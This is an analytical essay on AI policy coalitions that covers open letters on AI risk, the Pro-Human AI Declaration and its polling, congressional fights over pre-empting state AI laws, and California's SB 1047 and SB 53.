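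FLI counts 31,810 signatures on its pause letter, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed and then created a rival laboratory, xAI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A year after the letter, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre credited it with starting a global debate about a temporary halt in *The Pause Letter* (2024). The credit is fair, but the signers had asked for much more. FLI had already changed its request by October 2023, when it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about licensing AI.

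On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several researchers at Chinese universities. The three executives had not signed the letter calling for a pause ten weeks earlier, and they had probably not changed their minds about the danger since then. A pause would have stopped work in their own laboratories. They may also have sincerely thought it would fail, since any developer that ignored it would have gained ground.

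The center hoped to make extinction easier to discuss and to create common knowledge, meaning that people hold a belief and know that others hold it too. An official who privately worried about extinction could now cite the heads of three AI companies. That November, governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The center's statement may have helped, though ChatGPT's popularity had already made governments pay attention to AI.

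The signers still disagreed on remedies after endorsing the sentence. By September 2026 one signer, Geoffrey Hinton, was briefing senators for Bernie Sanders, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, while Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary tests.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

On 22 October 2025, FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

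Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the statement, but the Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers. Signers from outside the AI field included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

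The signature count later reached 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter, so a text with a remedy can attract more people than an earlier one did. The people missing were mainly the executives who would have had to obey it, while most members of the public gave up nothing by signing. The totals also depend on how hard organisers campaign. For example, an earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

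Supporters described the statement in different ways. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute reposted in March 2026, quotes two of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, said "experts want to ban it".

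The statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree or the public approves. Someone who expects a scientific consensus within a few years can read it as a safety requirement, while someone who thinks alignment is hopeless can read it as a permanent ban.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, did not think the signers needed to settle on a policy. He took them to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thought it important to make that view common knowledge, with or without a concrete short-term request. This is a good defence of a statement meant to change public opinion, but a legislator would still have to decide which training runs carry a substantial chance of creating superintelligence.

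### The meeting in New Orleans

FLI and its allies drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several workshops and finished it at a conference in a New Orleans hotel. The conference took place on 26–28 January 2026 according to the FLI text, but in early January according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen 2026). About 90 people came, including church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers. They did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, and the list of attendees remains private. Privacy probably made attending easier for people whose own members would have disliked the other guests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how representative the group was.

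FLI invited nobody from the AI industry to New Orleans. In 2017 it had brought technology leaders to Asilomar, where they wrote 23 principles that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at FLI, told Nguyen that corporate interests usually came to dominate such events because of the companies' size and money. She called their absence "a very deliberate design choice".

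Even the least popular position in the declaration had 94% approval among attendees. If everyone voted, about five people did not support it. Some of this agreement came from the choice of guests, because nobody there ran a company that would have to pay for testing or face lawsuits. But the guests disagreed about much else, so their agreement is still meaningful. Javorsky kept hearing that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong.

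Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly people agreed. He remembered them deciding that AI should not have legal personhood, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons. The published text includes the points about personhood and children, but its only clause on weapons covers weapons of mass destruction.

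### What the declaration settles

Dawn reported 34 principles, but the published text contains 33 under five headings. The principles include all three kinds of agreement that Sunstein distinguished.

| Kind of agreement | Clause, in brief | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract principle | Avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power | Whether to break up companies, regulate them or promote open models |
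| Abstract principle | Share the benefits of AI broadly | Whether to do so through taxes, wages or public ownership |
| Mid-level principle | Require independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Who reviews them, and what evidence is enough |
| Mid-level principle | Make developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls | Who pays when a stranger has altered an open-weight model |
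| Particular outcome | Deny AI systems legal personhood | Very little |
| Particular outcome | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | What counts as superintelligence, and who decides that the conditions hold |

Under the clause on superintelligence, development stops unless both conditions hold. The clause on independent oversight does not specify whether development can continue in the meantime. It covers systems "where controllability is not obvious", a description that supporters of a pause could apply to every frontier model. As with a licence, supporters of a pause and supporters of regulation could both back the clause while expecting opposite results.

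Two clauses can also conflict. For example, a costly review favours large companies and could strengthen the monopolies that another clause condemns. People can sign both clauses without deciding which matters more to them.

The declaration has no clause on open weights or on China, two subjects likely to divide its signers. PauseAI, which wants every country to stop, could therefore sign the same text as Bannon, who wants to shut China out.

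Signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and some limited their support further. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, endorsed the five headings in a separate statement. It then listed eight policies of its own, starting with stronger labour rights, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Nguyen's article at first named the whole federation as a signer, based on information from FLI, and The Verge later corrected it.

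Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, signed "in strong support" of the declaration's vision. It added that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration as we translate principles into actionable policy". A law on either subject would cost some companies money and help others, so signers would probably disagree over a draft.

### The sponsor's poll

FLI then tested the principles in an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points (Future of Life Institute, *AI Principles*, 2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points. The survey's margin is presumably larger because the pollsters weighted the answers to match the 2024 electorate and gave more weight to people who passed attention checks.

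The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey that asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, Statement A described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, strong privacy, protection for children and accountable companies. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which markets decide what works and safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing. Overall, 80% chose A and 10% chose B. Among Trump voters, 73% chose A, compared with 89% of Harris voters.

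Published accounts of the results differ partly because the pollsters asked two kinds of question. Nguyen reports support of 69% to 80%, which is the range for the paired statements. When people were asked about single principles, agreement ranged from 69% to 85%. It was highest for the principle that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems. The prohibition on superintelligence had 69% support, with 9% opposed.

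FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), ranks the principles differently, with human control of AI first at 83% and protection of children from exploitation second at 77%. In the longer report, at least four principles have more support than protecting children, including an off-switch at 83%, so the release's ranking appears to be wrong. The order near the top means little anyway, because gaps of two points are well within the margin of error.

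The wording of the main pair is a more serious problem. Statement A combines many attractive promises and mentions no cost, and respondents had no middle option. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and tested whether their preferences held when the wording changed. Most preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or a hands-off approach. The two polls are compatible, since someone can want superintelligence prohibited until it is safe and still prefer safeguards to a ban when offered both. Together they show that voters want limits on AI, but FLI's main pair doesn't show senators whether voters want a ban, a licence or audits.

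### From principles to bills

FLI began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, about a month before it released the declaration. It planned to spend up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Ekō started collecting names on its own site, *Pro Human Declaration*, and wants a million to show to policymakers and executives. People who sign there endorse only the five headings, which commits them to even less than the full text does.

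Some results were more concrete. On 9 March FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The announcement came five days after the declaration, so FLI and the state had probably arranged the work earlier. Aguirre and Tomicah Tillemann, who had signed for Project Liberty Institute, helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. One of its projects is to coordinate AI policy across state, federal and international bodies. The September assembly in Washington brought many of the declaration's supporters together again.

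In late March, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres that would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The first finding in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. Signed statements make that finding easy to defend. But the declaration does not mention data centres, so Sanders could cite the statements for the warning but not for the moratorium.

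His later bill with Greg Casar is much closer to the superintelligence statement, but stricter. It would make the prohibition permanent, whereas the statement would let it end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Companies that broke the law could face what Sanders's office called "the corporate death penalty".

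A signer who hopes somebody will eventually build superintelligence safely can consistently oppose this bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration but later declined to endorse the ban. His case suggests that some people who sign a statement may not support a bill, even when the statement includes the bill's main aim.

The companies' own promises may have helped Sen. Bernie Sanders more than the joint statements did. His office quoted OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, along with similar pledges by Meta and Anthropic. It presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. A promise to stop under stated conditions is harder to explain away than a general warning about extinction, which a company can say committed it to nothing.

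Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on milder rules. Neither chamber has voted on it.

Even the popular off-switch proposal met opposition in the Senate. In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The request failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because there was no recorded vote, the failure does not show how many senators would support the bill.

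House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. Their bill would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. The bipartisan bill would thus impose no requirements on companies, while the bill with prison sentences came from two progressives. No binding bill on superintelligence has yet drawn sponsors as varied as the declaration's signers. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

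After the November elections, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* that "The pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked some who took money from Silicon Valley, but he named no races and gave no figures. Candidates win for many reasons, and FLI's charitable status barred it from campaigning for any of them. The new members' votes on particular bills will be better evidence.

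### Whether pressure starts with a statement

A sceptic could conclude that joint statements only hide disputes without resolving them. The disagreements over the Sanders and Casar bill support this view, as does a remark by Alan Minsky, who leads the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the New Orleans meeting. He told Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. A text that nobody in politics has a reason to oppose probably has not settled much. Minsky was also too optimistic, since critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already called FLI's work doomerism.

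Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration, which she sees as a way to gather enough groups to worry lawmakers. She thinks her union would have had limited influence if it had pressed for child safety alone, and that legislators would take more notice of teachers allied with other unions, religious organisations and people from the opposing party. She said that if the government would not act, people had to force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles".

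Her argument requires only that the signers want some of the same things, even if their disputes remain unresolved. The evidence so far supports the first part of her argument. The declaration helped bring together groups that had little contact before, and some of them now have a standing organisation to coordinate their policy work. The evidence that their pressure moves legislators is weaker, because the main federal bills have not passed and Sanders had his own reasons for seeking a ban.

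When several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded that people must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. So even FLI, which specialises in joint statements, wanted a more specific demand to follow this one.

Weingarten's approach would face a harder test if the teachers' union and the conservative Institute for Family Studies had to endorse the same bill and keep supporting it through amendments. A bill to protect children from manipulative chatbots seems most promising, because both groups already want that for their own reasons. The prohibition on superintelligence is less promising, because its signers disagree about whether it is a ban.

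## Coalitions that block: the fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, unions, Republican governors, musicians and AI safety advocates helped defeat a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, though these groups would struggle to write a bill together. The plan was a form of pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject.

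A coalition can block a law more easily than it can pass one, because each member only has to prefer the status quo to the proposal, whereas passing a law requires a text that every necessary member prefers to its fallback. One group may dislike a proposal slightly and another intensely, for contradictory reasons, and both will still lobby against it. They don't need to define a frontier model or agree on what Congress should do instead. American procedure also helps them, since a bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

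Coalition members can also value the status quo for different reasons. In 2025 it let states keep passing their own AI laws, so a union could hope for limits on automated hiring and a conservative governor could hope for a ban on explicit deepfakes.

### The moratorium of 2025

That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills that can pass by a simple majority, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme as well as the $500 million in new AI money.

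Democrats on the committee published the opponents' objections under the title *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, then released ten more.

Governors of both parties objected. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that the budget bill was "a win for the American people" and that they shared Trump's vision of American AI dominance. They wanted only the pre-emption provision removed, because it would suspend laws they had already signed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. The AFL-CIO (2025), which opposed the whole bill, also objected to the provision because it would stop states from protecting workers, and called it "one of many reasons to oppose the current legislation".

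Forty state attorneys general objected that the ban would wipe out hundreds of existing and pending laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. In the same release, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over injuries or deaths caused by AI systems.

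Child-safety groups feared that chatbot companies would face no rules at all. Encode AI (2025), an AI policy group, joined Common Sense Media and others in leading more than 140 organisations against the ban on state AI laws. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that the ban would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products "with impunity". Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice.

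Populist conservatives distrusted the tech companies. Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis called the ban on state AI laws a "clear giveaway to tech giants", according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Godoy's *Teamsters president urges Congress to scrap AI state law ban* (2025) reports that Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters president, who had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, used almost the same words.

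AI safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also opposed the ban, and many of their supporters worry about catastrophic risk. But Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that almost nobody in the debate mentioned that risk, apart from the podcaster Joe Rogan. He thought the decisive opposition came from Republicans who cared about children, copyright and bias against conservatives.

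Mowshowitz concluded that opponents of a bad bill can use every available objection, including ones that are not their main concern, but supporters of a good bill have to argue for what matters most to them. One of his readers drew the opposite lesson, that a bill's sponsors should also add whatever brings in allies. Sponsors often do, as with the free permits in Washington State's climate law. But each addition becomes part of the law and may lose another ally's support, whereas opponents of the moratorium could add objections without harming the others.

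### How the compromise collapsed

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including those protecting children and artists. Cruz was sensibly trying to break up the blocking coalition by satisfying the opponents with the narrowest objections.

They refused the offer within a day. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so ARI warned that even the ELVIS Act might not survive. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text without consulting the group and had released it late at night. Both responses are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Davis's organisation and Bannon's show also campaigned against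 the deal. According to the Dallas Express, Davis later boasted that Google and Meta had "AI amnesty in the bag" that morning.

Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole provision. After 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz among the 99 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's wider bill.

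The vote makes the opposition look much stronger than it was. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their party before the final vote on the budget. The arithmetic supports him. Republicans held 53 seats, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill, so Cantwell's side needed four Republican votes. A reporter that night counted three likely Republican opponents. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

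A cleaner exemption might have succeeded. ARI, Encode and Common Sense Media had jointly asked senators to strike the provision rather than amend it, but Cruz needed Blackburn's approval, not theirs, and she might have kept to a deal that Nashville's musicians accepted. She also never rejected pre-emption in principle. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

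### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption have a serious argument about who gets to decide. A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule everywhere, including in states whose voters never chose it. Following many different rules is also costly. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", and others warned that Chinese companies would benefit from the confusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) thought a patchwork of rules would hurt small firms most, because they cannot afford the lawyers. It cited a report in which a quarter of small-business owners said that legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI tools. That figure doesn't show how many were worried about state AI laws in particular.

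The best-known estimate of the benefits of pre-emption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist expected pre-emption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies have to follow only those 131, though they may also spend money fighting the rest.

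Some people who fear AI also have reason to want a national rule. A federal office can use classified intelligence and negotiate with other governments, and it could probably attract experts whom most states could not.

These are arguments for a national standard, but the 2025 moratorium did not contain one. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media complained that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Mowshowitz added that Congress could always override a harmful state law later, just as the moratorium would have suspended laws already in force. Companies could reply that Congress is slow and that they would have to obey the law in the meantime. However, Congress's slowness is also a reason for states not to wait for it.

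### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general asked Congress to reject pre-emption and work with the states (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) describes their worries about scams and about chatbots that behave inappropriately with children. The Teamsters' *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab* asked members to email Congress, arguing that pre-emption would end the union's work on state rules for driverless vehicles and worker surveillance. The American Federation of Teachers (2025) and two other labour groups also sent a letter. The bill's text, released on 7 December, left pre-emption out after opposition from both parties (Demand Progress, 2026).

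The coalition had reassembled quickly because its members still only had to agree on opposing pre-emption. But an executive order didn't need a vote in Congress, and on 11 December Trump signed one that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, reviving the pressure Cruz had tried to use. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

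In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state ones, and EPIC disputed that too. But a state can weaken its law before a court settles such a dispute. Colorado faced lawsuits over its AI law from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and in May it replaced the law with a milder one that, in EPIC's view, dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts these disputes. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025. Opponents of pre-emption had won both fights in Congress but still lost some of what they were defending.

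### What happens when Congress offers a trade

In 2026 supporters of pre-emption began to offer something in return. On 20 March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC thought did little to protect the public. The same month Blackburn published her own framework, which would override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This fits what she had said the previous summer.

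In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed offer, a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people deploy them. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and submit to audits. In a document from Trahan's office (2026), the sponsors said they would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. They also proposed raising annual funding for the federal centre that would oversee the system from $15 million to $100 million.

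The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) shows last summer's allies disagreeing about the draft. The teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI favoured the audits but wanted states to keep leading. Check My Ads, a watchdog for online advertising, published a letter in which about 130 organisations, including Common Sense Media, asked Congress to reject the draft. NetChoice, an industry group, worried that the audits could expose trade secrets.

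Haworth also said that the draft gave away child-safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That seems too strong, since the audits and reports were a real concession and laws on deployment would have survived. But the audits and reports mainly benefit people who fear catastrophic accidents. A union that wants limits on automated firing gets little from an audit of bioweapon risks, and it could lose if courts read the ban on state laws broadly.

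On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. States could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill keeps state laws that protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI or apply to everyone.

Several AI policy groups now praised the new bill. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had favoured repairing the June draft, and in a release from Lori Trahan's office he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was a step in the right direction but left important issues unresolved. ARI was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, pointed out that the bill would pre-empt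 state laws immediately, although the audit system would take years to build. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the pre-emption would be permanent.

| Who | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI | July bill | Strong support, with some flaws to fix |
| Encode | July bill | Supports the direction and wants further changes |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | July bill | Supports the direction, but state laws should last until federal replacements are ready |
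| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July bill | Wants critical changes, especially to pre-emption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | June draft | Likes the audits but wants states to lead |
| Common Sense Media | June draft | Reject it |
| American Federation of Teachers | June draft | "Hard no" |
| Chip Roy | June draft | Rejects pre-emption |

Encode, ARI and Common Sense Media had signed the same letter against the moratorium a year earlier. The later responses were to different texts, so some groups that rejected the draft may dislike the July bill less. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear. Groups whose main fear is a disaster at a frontier developer can get most of what they want from one federal law. Child-safety groups and unions depend on states to regulate many uses of AI, including uses nobody has thought of yet. A deal on frontier models therefore gives them less and makes them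 wonder what Congress will pre-empt next.

The November elections strengthened the opponents' fallback, because Democrats will control the House from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. The change would address Haworth's complaint about a ceiling and Carson's about states losing protection before the audits exist.

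It would also remove much of what companies wanted from the trade, since they could still face different rules in every state. But their own fallback is poor. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, and he signed it anyway. A company that expects more such laws might accept a federal floor if the floor discouraged some states from writing their own. Otherwise, the company could support the version Republicans prefer and wait for a friendlier Congress.

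Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A law that required incident reports sooner than the federal deadline would clearly qualify, but one that required a different kind of audit might not. A company could argue in court that such an audit rule was different from the federal one but no more protective.

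## Coalitions that legislate: state laws on frontier AI

The state laws that Trahan's outline would keep as a floor derive largely from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never took effect. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it with the backing of the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws, and their sponsors borrowed heavily from one another's texts.

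### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models developed with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. When California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June 2024, 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to check whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The attorney general could have sought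 penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

From 2028 the bill would also have required developers to get a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model, and a new state agency would have accredited the auditors. This requirement would have worked roughly like a licence, although the committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

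### Who answers for an altered model

The hardest dispute was about open weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further on new data, and the original developer cannot stop them. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for an altered copy unless whoever fine-tuned it had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill.

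The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across changes that large. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI told customers that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens. That is a 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training text, so a stranger could presumably change a model's behaviour for very little money.

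The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. In a statement quoted by Reason magazine, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, predicted that developers would respond by ceasing to release open models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, added that students and academic researchers would lose the models they study. She also feared that the shutdown rule would make programmers reluctant to build on software that someone could delete.

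In June, the committee had already addressed Li's fear about shutdown by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the "kill switch" among several provisions that opponents had misdescribed. The complaint about liability had more merit than the one about shutdown.

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the sponsors, explained that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties. This protected start-ups and academics who modify open models, but it did less for companies that publish them. If a start-up spent $5 million altering a model, the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent the altered copy from causing a catastrophe. Another amendment helped these companies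 somewhat by limiting their responsibility to harms their model had caused or "materially enabled".

In a July letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) gave the best argument for holding developers responsible. It wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not prevent it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse. This argument is weaker for open weights, because other people can train the refusal away. A duty to prevent misuse therefore burdens open developers more, which divides people who fear the spread of dangerous models from people who fear concentrated power.

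### The split and the veto

Anthropic's letter offered support only if the legislature narrowed the bill. The company wanted to remove the new agency, limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and leave the content of safety plans to the companies. The August amendments met many of these requests by removing the agency, allowing civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, and making the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs", according to Fortune (2024).

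Other companies remained opposed. The Markup (2024) reported that Meta thought the bill would deter innovation, that Google expected it to drive AI development out of California, and that more than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter against it with the investor Y Combinator. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Fortune (2024) had reported earlier that Li opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research group, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

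The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August the Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then approved it by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The concessions softened Anthropic's position, but more senators voted against the amended bill than against the original.

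Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

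The sponsors had defended the $100 million limit as a way to protect start-ups and win their support, but it gave Governor Newsom a reason to veto the bill. A year later he signed a law that relied on an even narrower limit, so the weight of the bill's duties and the number of companies that objected to them probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

### The expert report and SB 53

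Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li, one of the bill's most prominent critics, therefore helped write the terms of its successor.

In its final report, in June 2025, the group favoured requiring companies to disclose risks over telling them how to build models. It compared AI companies to tobacco companies that had hidden their research on cancer, and argued that developers know most about their models' dangers. It recommended incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and thresholds that officials could update.

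Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists further changes that he made by early September to meet objections:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
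- The revenue at which a developer faced the strictest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- Contractors, including outside testers, lost whistleblower protection. Anthropic had asked for the same change to SB 1047.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered.

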